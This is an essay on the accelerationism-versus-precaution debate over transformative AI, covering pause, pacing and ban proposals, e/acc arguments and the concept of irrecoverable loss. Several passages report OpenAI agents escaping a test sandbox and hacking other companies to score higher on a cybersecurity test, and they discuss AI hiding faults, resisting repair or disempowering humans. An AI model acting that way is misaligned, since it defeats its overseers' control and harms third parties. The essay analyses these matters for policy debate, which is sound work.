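# Accelerationism versus precaution in transformative AI: is speed worth the risk of irrecoverable damage?

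## What the two sides disagree about

Accelerationism and precaution are rival positions on how fast people should build very capable artificial intelligence. Accelerationists want developers to go faster, or at least want nobody to slow them down. They argue that with every year of delay, people die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure, and knowledge and wealth arrive later than they could have. Advocates of precaution want developers to slow down or stop, because AI might irreversibly damage ecosystems, institutions or humanity itself.

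Much of the argument depends on two terms, transformative AI and superintelligence. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because this definition is based on effects, a very large number of cheap systems, each about as good as a competent engineer or clerk, might meet it. Superintelligence is defined by ability, as AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable than superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe it as human-level performance across all cognitive domains. They expect AGI to come first and to make superintelligence arrive sooner, since an AGI could do AI research. Writers often shift between these terms, but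 a reason to expect an economic boom or a wave of job losses is not by itself a reason to expect machines that humans cannot control.

As of December 2026, AI has changed the world less than steam and factories did, but it is advancing quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that within four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Models also work as agents, completing long computer tasks by themselves, and help build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei names recursive self-improvement as the main cause of a drastic speed-up since the summer. Control over these systems has not kept pace. In July 2026 OpenAI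 disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Whether, how fast, and which kinds first

The debate mixes three questions: whether to build transformative AI at all, how fast to build it, and which kinds to build first. Many people don't take the same side on all three.

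In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the size of the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He recalls that people used to see AI as a gamble with a fixed chance of disaster, where the only choice was whether to build it, and he thinks that view is mistaken. If he is right, whether AI is worth building depends on how it is built and how fast.

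Others would make development wait until certain conditions are met. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that in late 2025 more than 1,000 experts and public figures, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants no training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, unless someone can guarantee their safety. It adds that the alignment problem, making an AI reliably pursue what people intend, may have no solution, in which case nobody should ever train such systems. Nobody knows whether a halt with a condition like that is temporary or permanent until the research succeeds or people give up on it.

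Which kinds of AI to build first gets less attention than it deserves. In *Stop!* (2026), Geoff Ralston, former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, begs the laboratories to stop building self-improving AI, yet he believes that advanced AI will save lives. He would rather fund specialised models, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. PauseAI also exempts narrow tools, such as software that recognises cancer in medical images. Halting general models would lead to far fewer deaths than accelerationists suppose if narrow ones can deliver most of the medical gains, but exempting narrow models would save far fewer lives if the cures need machines that can reason across all of biology and run research programmes on their own. Amodei, who came to AI from biology, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to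 ten years.

### Damage from speed and damage at any pace

Slowing down prevents only the harm that haste causes. A rough test is to suppose that the same AI arrives ten years later, with people living and governing as usual in the meantime. If the harm would then be smaller, speed was part of its cause. Otherwise, the harm comes from what the AI can do, and delay only postpones it.

If an economy loses a tenth of its occupations over thirty years, older workers can retire and younger ones can train for other work. The same loss in three years leaves displaced workers without new jobs to move into. Rapid change is also hard for legislatures, which Amodei compares to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, with AI companies as the hobbits trying to hurry him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and long a leading advocate of acceleration, came to a related view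 after his company's agents broke out. He said on a podcast, quoted by Axios, that developers may have to pace themselves to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels".

Other harms would arrive at any pace of development. A government that can cheaply read and analyse every citizen's messages has that power whether the software appears in 2027 or 2037. Scher and colleagues list such surveillance among the large dangers they think humanity would probably survive, along with biological weapons and wars set off by new military capabilities. They regard AI systems capable of permanently disempowering humans as a more irreversible danger. In Vennavally-Rao's *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (2026), the Montreal researcher David Krueger warns that slowing down will not be enough to avert disaster of this kind.

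Much of the disagreement over speed is about how difficult safety research is. Slowing down does nothing by itself about a machine with dangerous goals, but it gives researchers more time to learn how to give machines better ones. In 2023, Amodei dismissed calls for a pause because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra months. The models of the day were too weak to deceive anybody or to act coherently in the world, and he writes that studying them for such dangers was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. Scher and colleagues consider the problem so hard, and the field so young, that the wait might have to last decades.

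Delay also causes harm, some of it as irreversible as any harm speed could cause. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### Four courses of action

The proposals now in circulation fall roughly into four: full speed, pacing, a pause and a long ban.

In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued for developing AI "as fast as we can", a phrase CBS News quoted in its headline. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports him saying in the same interview that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, so he accepts restraint on what companies sell but not on what they develop. Only weeks earlier, he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) recalls in *Huang said pace yourselves in August.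 Now he says 0%*. The 0% is Huang's estimate of the chance that AI ends the world by 2030.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI improves, without stopping it. Amodei is its best-known advocate, though more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories had already asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026). He wants companies to keep training models but take adequate time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators checking that they have. He considers a full stop infeasible, and also undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and humanity would forgo great benefits. He also opposes a full stop because he believes careful developers can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

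At a New York conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, called for an indefinite halt to the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold and voice models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel*. Under his proposal, companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and could meanwhile make them more secure and help to patch critical infrastructure. Hendrycks used to prefer narrow technical rules, but he says the companies blocked those for years, which leaves only "a more blunt intervention". Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink who sat on the same panel, replied that enforcing a pause would take a surveillance state.

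Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a long, worldwide ban. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence made with anything like present techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. In the book's online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they write that a state which understood the danger would no more want to cheat than to kill its own population, because no one can yet harness a superintelligence for benefits. For states that don't understand the danger, they want monitoring and, as a last resort, military force, even at the risk of war. They note that treaties and threats have prevented the large-scale use of nuclear weapons for over eighty years, and suggest that another eighty years before superintelligence "might well be enough".

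The comparison with nuclear weapons helps Yudkowsky and Soares less than they think. The bomb already existed when the eighty years they cite began, and several states went on to build their own. A ban on superintelligence would have to hold before anyone had seen one. Their argument about cheating also depends on world leaders believing in the danger, and they concede that leaders may never believe in it.

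Scher and colleagues at the institute propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The upper limit is about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could lawfully train a new model on R1's scale. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they get more ability out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would forgo beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

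The two sides disagree partly because they estimate the danger differently, though this explains less than one might expect. Huang puts the near-term risk at zero, while Yudkowsky and Soares treat extinction as the straightforward result of going ahead. Between these extremes, a person's estimate is a poor guide to their position. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, which they call unacceptable given how strictly governments treat far smaller risks in the nuclear industry. They also quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, a broader category than extinction. Amodei still opposes a halt because he thinks careful work can reduce the risk while development continues, but Scher and colleagues think it cannot do so in time.

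### The word "accelerationism"

The camp that favours speed takes its name from accelerationism, an idea that began on the political left before the dispute over AI. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari described capitalism as a force that dissolves inherited customs and hierarchies. They wondered whether the revolutionary path might be to push that process further instead of withdrawing from it. In the 1990s, Nick Land and a circle at the University of Warwick, the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, took up the idea but dropped most of its hope for human liberation. They imagined a capitalism that keeps revolutionising itself until artificial intelligence surpasses and eliminates humanity.

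The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the label "accelerationism" in 2010 as a criticism. A few years later, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-wing version that would take over the technology and infrastructure capitalism has built, especially automation, and use them to get beyond capitalism. Nick Land moved the other way, towards an anti-democratic politics in which chief executives would run states.

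Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began with a newsletter that four pseudonymous writers published online in May 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry that AI could cause extinction. The best known of the four was later identified as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer. E/acc favours fast, largely unrestricted technological progress, above all in AI. It keeps Land's enthusiasm for markets and machines but promises a much happier outcome. Many people who want AI quickly, including Huang, did not get their views from this tradition and argue instead that AI will benefit jobs, medicine or national strength.

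Violent white supremacists also call themselves accelerationists. They believe terrorism should hasten the collapse of society so that a white ethnostate can replace it. This use of the term is unrelated to the question of how fast to build AI.

### What may be risked, for whose gain, and who decides

The four courses leave open who should choose between them, and the people now making the case usually have a stake in the outcome. Huang sells the chips that full speed requires. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for pacing, his company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial rivalry makes the dangers worse, and so doubts that the industry should regulate itself. These interests do not make the arguments false, but they give outsiders a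 reason to want someone else to make the decision.

The gains from speed may also not go to the areas its advocates emphasize. Hendrycks told the New York panel that the leading laboratories make their money from coding, so all of them except Google have hardly anyone working on health, and some have one employee or none. Yet medicine is the most moving reason for haste, and patients who are dying now have the most to lose from delay.

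The two sides disagree about how much some people may risk on behalf of everyone, who stands to gain, and who has the right to approve the risk. Letting governments or a treaty body decide raises Hodak's worry about surveillance. Leaving the decision to companies lets a few firms risk the lives of people who never agreed to it. The signatories of the 2025 statement would give the public something close to a veto, but that would also bind patients who would have accepted the risk.

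## The arguments for building advanced AI as fast as possible

Accelerationists give four main arguments for speed: AI will make people healthier and richer, whoever delays it is to blame for the deaths it would have prevented, the laws of physics favour ever more intelligence, and engineers can make a technology safe only by building and using it. Writers often combine these arguments, but a person can accept one and reject the rest, so this section briefly lists the premises of each one separately.

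### What slowing AI withholds

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023), whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, names three sources of economic growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep raising living standards. He expects AI to contribute the most because he thinks every other improvement depends on intelligence, and he calls AI a "universal problem solver".

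1. Technology has produced most of the gains in human life and wealth, and only technology can go on producing them.
2. AI is the strongest technology yet, because it can help to solve almost any problem.
3. Slowing a technology withholds the gains it would have brought in the meantime.
4. So slowing AI withholds larger gains than slowing anything else would.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute as a historical claim. Living standards barely moved for thousands of years and rose steeply only from the eighteenth century, as machines spread. Premise 2 is more doubtful, because a technology powerful enough to solve almost any problem is also powerful enough to cause some very large ones. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are too close together to separate. Andreessen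 counts only the gains that slowing AI would hold back, but slowing it would hold back harms too.

Accelerationists can argue that anyone who fears AI because it could be so powerful should also expect great benefits from it. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that nearly every story in which AI kills everyone assumes an extraordinarily capable AI. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, for example, machines quickly invent molecular nanotechnology, and the essay replies that the same technology could cure ageing. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, another essay on the forum, cites simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labour speeds up economic growth tenfold or more. AI would then drive most other innovation, so pausing it now would be like pausing electricity in 1880.

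Both replies show that delay could cause great losses, but not that the good outcome is more likely than the bad one, since a very powerful technology makes both possible. The comparison with electricity also leaves out what worries people most about AI, that it might work against its owners, which nobody in 1880 had reason to expect of a generator.

Andreessen also disputes the idea that a few companies will keep the gains. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators capture only about 2 percent of the value they create, with the rest going to everyone else. The figure is good evidence that customers gain from new products, but it leaves out harm to people who never bought them. Leaded petrol, for example, saved drivers money and earned its makers a profit, but it also harmed children who breathed the lead.

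### Whether delay is a kind of killing

Andreessen writes that slowing AI will cost lives. He calls deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but people stopped it from being built.

1. AI would prevent deaths that will otherwise happen.
2. Anyone who slows AI stops it from preventing some of them.
3. Stopping a rescue is morally the same as killing.
4. So slowing AI is a form of murder.

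Premise 3 conflicts with the distinction most people draw between killing someone and failing to save them. Pushing a stranger into a river seems much worse than walking past while he drowns. Philosophers disagree about whether the difference is real. In 1975 James Rachels described a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. A second man plans the same crime, but as he comes in, the child slips, hits his head and goes under, and the man watches him drown. Rachels thought the two men equally wicked, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally in itself. Philippa Foot gave a pair of cases that suggest it does. A driver hurrying to save five people may leave one person elsewhere to die, but may not run over someone stuck on the road to reach the five. Nearly everyone judges the two cases differently, even though one person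 dies and five live in both.

A government that orders a pause is more like someone who holds back a rescuer about to throw a rope, which is much worse than walking past. This is the most favourable reading of Andreessen's charge of murder, and if the person had no good reason to interfere, many of us would call it close to killing. But a coastguard who stops a volunteer's boat from going out to a swimmer, because it might ram a crowded ferry in the storm, is not a murderer even if the swimmer drowns. Murder also normally involves an intention to kill or an extreme indifference to life, and people who want to slow AI say they are trying to keep everyone alive.

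The distinction can also count against the people who build AI. Patients who die during a pause die of their diseases, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people through something developers had made. Anyone who agrees with Foot should therefore find a death from reckless building harder to excuse than a death from waiting. Rachels's view counts all the deaths equally, so those who hold it have to estimate how many people would die under each choice. Andreessen needs to show that the danger from AI is small before he can reach his conclusion on either view.

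Accelerationists might answer that carmakers and drug companies also impose risks on strangers, and nobody calls them killers if they took proper care. That is fair, but the two sides would then have to debate how much care is proper, and advocates of pacing would welcome that debate.

Premises 1 and 2 also have a weakness, because nobody knows which delays cause deaths. Even with a new model, a cure needs laboratory experiments, clinical trials, factories and clinics before it reaches patients. If the trials take longest, training the model six months later may not delay the cure at all. Medical advances can also depend on other industries. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners needed industries that didn't exist yet, such as large plants for liquefying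 helium.

Not knowing who the victims will be is no excuse by itself, since we hold factory owners responsible for releasing a carcinogen even though they don't know who will fall ill. But the owners can at least know that their pollution adds to the number of deaths. Officials who delay a training run can't be sure whether they have raised or lowered the total, because the model might have harmed people. This weakens the charge against them, but accelerationists can still demand that anyone who asks for delay say who is likely to die waiting. That demand is serious because disease kills so many people every day.

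### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism began with a claim about physics. Its founding texts include *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a 2022 post by Guillaume Verdon (writing as Beff Jezos) and a co-founder known as bayeslord. These texts start from free energy, the energy available to do work, and entropy, roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless. Drawing on the physicist Jeremy England, they say that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to arrange itself to capture and use up more of that energy. They describe life, intelligence and capitalism as successive examples of this process.

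1. Physics makes futures in which matter captures more free energy, and turns it into entropy, far more probable than other futures.
2. Intelligent beings and market economies are good at this, and machine intelligence would be better.
3. People ought to help along what the universe favours.
4. So people ought to speed up machine intelligence.

The theorem behind premise 1 is valid, but it is narrower than Verdon and bayeslord's argument requires. It compares the chance that a process runs forwards with the chance that it runs exactly backwards. The first is larger by a factor of e<sup>ΔS/k</sup>, where ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant, which is why a broken egg never reassembles itself. Because the theorem compares a process only with its own reversal, it does not show whether a galaxy full of machines is more likely than a quiet Earth. England also worked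 on collections of molecules, and Verdon and bayeslord extend his idea to companies and states mostly by analogy.

Thermodynamics also provides no basis for choosing a speed. It determines which way a change tends to go, but not how fast. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature, yet diamonds last longer than humans have existed. Other reactions release energy so fast that they are explosions.

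Even if premises 1 and 2 were true, they would describe only what is likely to happen, while premise 3 says what people ought to do. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts alone don't imply an "ought" unless somebody adds a value. A reader made this point in a comment on the post, using the example of a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because, he says, the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. She would want another doctor even if everything he told her about how nitrogen moves through an ecosystem were correct.

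It is also odd to join a movement for something the universe is certain to do anyway. If the outcome isn't certain, because people could choose a different future, they need a reason to want this one other than its high probability.

The obvious way to fix the argument is to replace premise 3 with an explicit value, that more intelligence and more consciousness are good wherever they occur. Verdon and bayeslord seem to believe this. They hope consciousness will spread to the stars, say it must leave biology behind to get there, and compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth. Physics doesn't rule out this value, but the argument no longer offers much to human beings, whom the machines may replace. It also depends on the machines being conscious, which the post supports only weakly. Verdon and bayeslord argue that unfeeling "zombie" intelligences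 would lose out to conscious ones, but they simply assume that large, complex minds become conscious and that consciousness is an advantage. If they are wrong, building AI faster could hasten the arrival of a universe without consciousness.

Accelerationists disagree about whether people will control the process they want to speed up. Andreessen borrows Nick Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the loop in which markets and technology drive each other on. He insists that this machine works for people and that they will always be its masters. Land, in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, says that it grows only in order to grow, and describes mankind as its "temporary host, not its master". A reader who wants AI to lengthen human lives has good reason to prefer Andreessen's account, but Andreessen gives no argument that people will stay in control.

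### Learning by building

The argument from trial and error is the most practical of the four. Andreessen borrows part of it from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner can collect it. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* applies the idea to safety, arguing that aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthetics became safer mainly because huge numbers of people used them and engineers fixed the problems that showed up, and that long periods of abstract thought or laboratory experiments did much less.

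1. People discover most faults in a technology only when many of them are using it in the real world.
2. Once they have found a fault, they can repair it.
3. AI resembles earlier technologies in both ways.
4. So halting AI would halt the process that makes it safe.

Aviation is a good case for premises 1 and 2. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner, and its sales never recovered after three early crashes. Rival manufacturers studied what had gone wrong and built much safer jets. Nielsen calls this a safety loop, and says it works well when the danger is immediate and visible to the customer, but badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over people who didn't buy the product. For example, early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were much safer in the kitchen.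 It took decades to understand that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Governments then had to agree on a treaty, with help from the chemical company DuPont, which had been looking for substitutes for years.

The ozone layer survived because it thinned slowly enough. In general, trial and error works only if

time to notice the fault + time to repair it < time until nobody can repair it.

For the Comet, the time available to correct a fault (the right-hand side) was practically unlimited, because a crash killed passengers but left the world's engineers able to keep working. An AI fault that killed everyone, or left machines in control that nobody could switch off, would make that time very short, and Premise 2 would fail completely. Unlike an aeroplane, a capable AI might also increase the time needed for correction (the left-hand side) by hiding its faults or resisting repair.

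Our record of repairing the damage from past technologies is less reassuring than it looks, because only a species that survived them can look back. We would find a long run of successful repairs whether the danger had been small or large. Verdon and bayeslord make a similar mistake when they appeal to the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection improves a population faster when its members differ more. They conclude that society should run many varied experiments and that regulators should not suppress them. But selection works by letting the failures die while others carry on. This is fine for start-ups, but there is only one human civilisation, so nobody would be left to learn from an experiment that caused extinction.

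Accelerationists have several replies, some of them good. One is that a worldwide regulator would also be an experiment. Verdon and bayeslord warn that top-down control has no protection against corruption at the top, so a mistake there would affect everybody at once. Another is that AI's effects may arrive slowly enough for people to repair the damage. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that the large economic and social effects will take decades, because people adopt new applications much more slowly than researchers invent new methods. But slow adoption protects people only from AI that needs their cooperation to do harm, and the OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment did so without anyone adopting them.

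The essayist replies more boldly that today's models behave well in the great majority of conversations, and that the fear that they are deceiving us rests only on a logical possibility. Given that escape, this is too generous. Accelerationists can say that the episode is an example of trial and error working, since OpenAI found the fault and could still act on it. But success with systems as capable as today's is rather weak evidence about a superintelligence.

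A reader of the essay objected that if people adapt to a technology by living with it, they will adapt more easily when it changes gradually. Learning from each trial also takes time, and when developers release a new model before anyone has understood the last one, they repeat the old mistakes with a more powerful one. The trial-and-error argument is therefore a reason not to stop, but it doesn't support going as fast as possible.

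### A version without the murder or the physics

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes the strongest recent case for speed, partly by conceding so much. It makes no appeal to thermodynamics, and it accepts that some delays would be worthwhile. It would support waiting one year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not waiting ten years to cut it by one point. With eight billion people alive, a ten-point cut would save 800 million lives on average, and a one-point cut would save 80 million. The essay weighs this against the nearly one billion people who would die during a ten-year delay and whom faster medical progress might have saved.

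This sum counts only people alive now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction matters more than billions of present lives, because so many people might live in the far future. The essayist answers that this argument fits an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind, better than it fits AI, because machines that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. Human extinction would be a disaster for eight billion people, but intelligent life from Earth could still spread through space.

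That reply works only for someone who would accept the machines as heirs. People who care about their grandchildren, or about human art and languages, would still lose them. The essayist also says that nobody can foresee a policy's effects over very long periods, and that we would laugh at a housing policy justified by its effects over a billion years. This is a sensible general rule, but extinction is an exception, because if everybody dies in 2035, we know that nobody will be alive in 2135.

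Most of the case, though, rests on two empirical claims: that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. Without the second claim, even a small risk could justify a short wait. Amodei challenges that claim directly in his case for pacing, arguing that researchers can now learn a great deal in an extra year or two. The essayist adds a presumption in favour of liberty, arguing that slowing a whole society requires coercion. That presumption puts the burden of proof on advocates of delay, but it doesn't establish how much proof they need, and most defenders of liberty don't extend it to endangering other people without their consent.

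### Speeding up some things and not others

Some writers share this optimism but do not want everything to go faster. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto with an essay within weeks. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) praised the essay for combining ideas that people usually set against each other. Buterin agrees that technology has brought massive benefits, but he makes an exception for superintelligent AI, which he thinks might doom humanity or leave people permanently without power if developers build it the wrong way.

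Buterin calls his alternative d/acc. In *d/acc* (2025), which restates the idea, he says the *d* stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive. He argues that people should above all speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, air filters that stop infections and software that is hard to hack. He keeps the premise that technology has produced most of the gains in human life, but drops the assumption that slowing any technology mainly withholds gains. He also wants the defences spread among many people, which avoids giving one government the power that accelerationists fear.

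Although Vitalik Buterin calls himself a kind of accelerationist, in 2025 he proposed ways to restrain AI. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025), he suggested making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable, and building a "soft pause" into hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* questions whether people would stick to d/acc, since future generations may face incentives that make it hard to follow. It favors leaving them good incentives over a culture that tells them what to do. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* raises a harder problem. Replying to a reader who suggested speeding up tools like AlphaFold while slowing down large language models, it argues that general-purpose agents will do far more for health than AlphaFold, and that they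 are dangerous for the same reason they are useful. If so, sorting technologies into safe and dangerous ones works well for simple cases like air filters but poorly for general-purpose agents, the AI that matters most.

Nielsen, a scientist, starts from that problem. He wrote a book on neural networks and later considered taking it offline because he began to doubt whether he should work on technology at all. He worries most about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple method by which a small group could do catastrophic damage, such as an easy way to make a deadly pandemic. He thinks a superintelligence would speed up the discovery of such recipes even if it obeyed its users perfectly, since some users are malicious. He admits that this belief rests largely on intuition and that economists, unlike physicists, tend not to share it.

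Nielsen advocates being a "wise optimist", someone who accepts the danger and works to overcome it. He compares people who deny the danger in the name of optimism to a cancer patient who chooses to feel positive and skips treatment. He wants "coceleration", in which safety and capability speed up together, but he doubts that the market can supply enough safety. Companies have good commercial reasons to make a chatbot polite and helpful, but doing so attracts customers and speeds up development, while dangers to everyone else get less attention. Safeguards can also be removed once a model is public. Nielsen describes an exercise in which participants asked Meta's Llama 2 model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The original usually refused, but a version with its safeguards removed gave some of them nearly all the information they needed.

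Nielsen still hopes for enormous gains from AI but drops the premise that people will repair whatever goes wrong, at least when the repair is left to markets. He is less sure what should replace the market. One idea is to tax AI in proportion to the danger it creates, with no upper limit for a system able to wipe out humanity. He concedes that setting the rate would be very hard. He notes that three successive American administrations priced the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $50, under $10 and over $200, even though carbon dioxide is easier to measure than the danger from AI.

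Venkatesh Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) argues that accelerationists can support slower development without giving up any of their hopes. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a soldiers' maxim which means that people who hurry lose more time to mistakes than they gain. De Havilland, for example, beat its rivals to the jet airliner but then lost the market to them. Similarly, an AI company that caused a disaster might bring on the long ban that accelerationists dread. If this reasoning is right, slower development need not delay the gains from AI, so premise 3 of the welfare argument fails, though the rest of the argument can stand.

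Whether the maxim holds for AI depends on how likely an accident is at full speed and how long it would delay progress. If accidents are rare and governments tolerate them, pacing only delays the cures. If one bad accident would shut down the field for twenty years, even someone who cares only about getting the cures soon should accept a delay of a year or two to avoid it.

Pacing also appeals to people whose main concern, as in *We Should Slow Down* (2026), is giving society time to adapt. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) points out that pacing can include going faster when security and institutions are in good shape, whereas a pause might leave the world to restart from a worse position. He adds that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice. An accelerationist and a cautious regulator could both support it today and later discover that they meant very different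 speeds.

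## What makes a loss irrecoverable

Trial and error works only while people can still repair what went wrong, so both sides need a way to recognise losses that nobody can repair. Such losses are usually called "irreversible", but taken literally the word covers everything that happens. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody can use the oil during those years. The literal meaning doesn't help people decide what to protect, because it applies equally to a tennis match and the extinction of the tiger.

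Scientists often leave "irreversible" undefined too. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) examined 91 articles in which reversibility was central, and about three quarters of them did not define it. Buhr and colleagues noticed that researchers use the word both for changes that are final, such as extinction, and for changes that are irreversible only on a chosen timescale, such as the melting of an ice sheet that could grow back over many thousands of years.

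Whether a loss counts as irreversible can depend on the timescale chosen. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, used to call a change irreversible if nature took much longer to recover than the damage had taken to happen. It now compares the recovery time with the period of interest instead. If a lake turns foul in two years and takes twenty to clear, the damage could count as irreversible under the old definition, but not under the new one if the period of interest is a century. Both definitions consider only natural recovery and leave out anything people might do to help.

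### Lost flexibility and lost uniqueness

Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm usually mean one of two things. The first, which concerns economists, is a loss of flexibility. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or open it to loggers. The officials don't yet know how much either use will be worth. If they keep the forest they can still log it later, but if they log it they can't undo the decision. Waiting is therefore worth some lost income. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value".

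Fisher later listed the conditions under which this argument works. People must be uncertain about future costs and benefits, they must expect to learn more with time, and at least one of their choices must be hard to undo. That choice doesn't have to put anything precious at stake. Spending money on advertising is irreversible in this sense because the company can't get the money back, whereas putting it in a bank account is not.

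Environmental ethicists worry instead about losing something unique. If tigers die out, no sum of money or other animal can replace them, and anyone who thinks otherwise misunderstands what people value in tigers. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable, meaning that no single scale measures them all. Sunstein adds that incommensurable goods are not infinitely valuable. People love their friends but won't spend everything they own to visit them, and parents take some precautions for their children but not every possible one.

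One reply is that markets can handle unique things even if officials can't price them. *Incommensurability and Property Rights in the Natural Environment* (Christmas, 2017) argues that incommensurability rules out cost-benefit analysis, in which officials invent a price for a meadow, but not a market in which the meadow's owner can refuse to sell. This works for a meadow but helps little with a risk to everyone alive, because no one can refuse that risk for themselves while others accept it.

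Flexibility and irreplaceable things can be lost separately. A company that abandons a half-built factory loses flexibility but nothing irreplaceable. When the last speaker of a language dies of old age, something unique is lost even though nobody faced a choice that waiting could have improved.

### Four questions

A working test for irrecoverable loss has to cover both meanings:

1. Can anyone restore what was lost?
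2. How long would that take?
3. What would it cost, and could the people who must pay afford it?
4. Would a substitute do?

A loss is irrecoverable if no later action can restore or adequately replace what was lost within the period that matters to those who bear the loss. Whether a loss meets this definition depends on what was lost and who lost it. A storm that fells an oak in a park has destroyed that oak for good, but walkers who only wanted shade can plant another tree or put up an awning. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein counts a loss as irreparable even when people can do something about it, but not enough.

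The question about substitutes is the hardest. To help answer it, Page and Heyward (2017), in *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, separate things people use as a means from things that are part of what they live for. If the caribou that Inuit hunters eat vanish, food from a shop can replace the meat. But some Inuit groups also regard the hunt, with its skills and shared work, as part of what makes them a distinct people, and shop food can't replace that. Page and Heyward suggest telling the two kinds of thing apart by listening to how people describe them. Someone who needs a piece of land only for its soil will talk about crops, while someone who holds it sacred will tell stories about how it became sacred.

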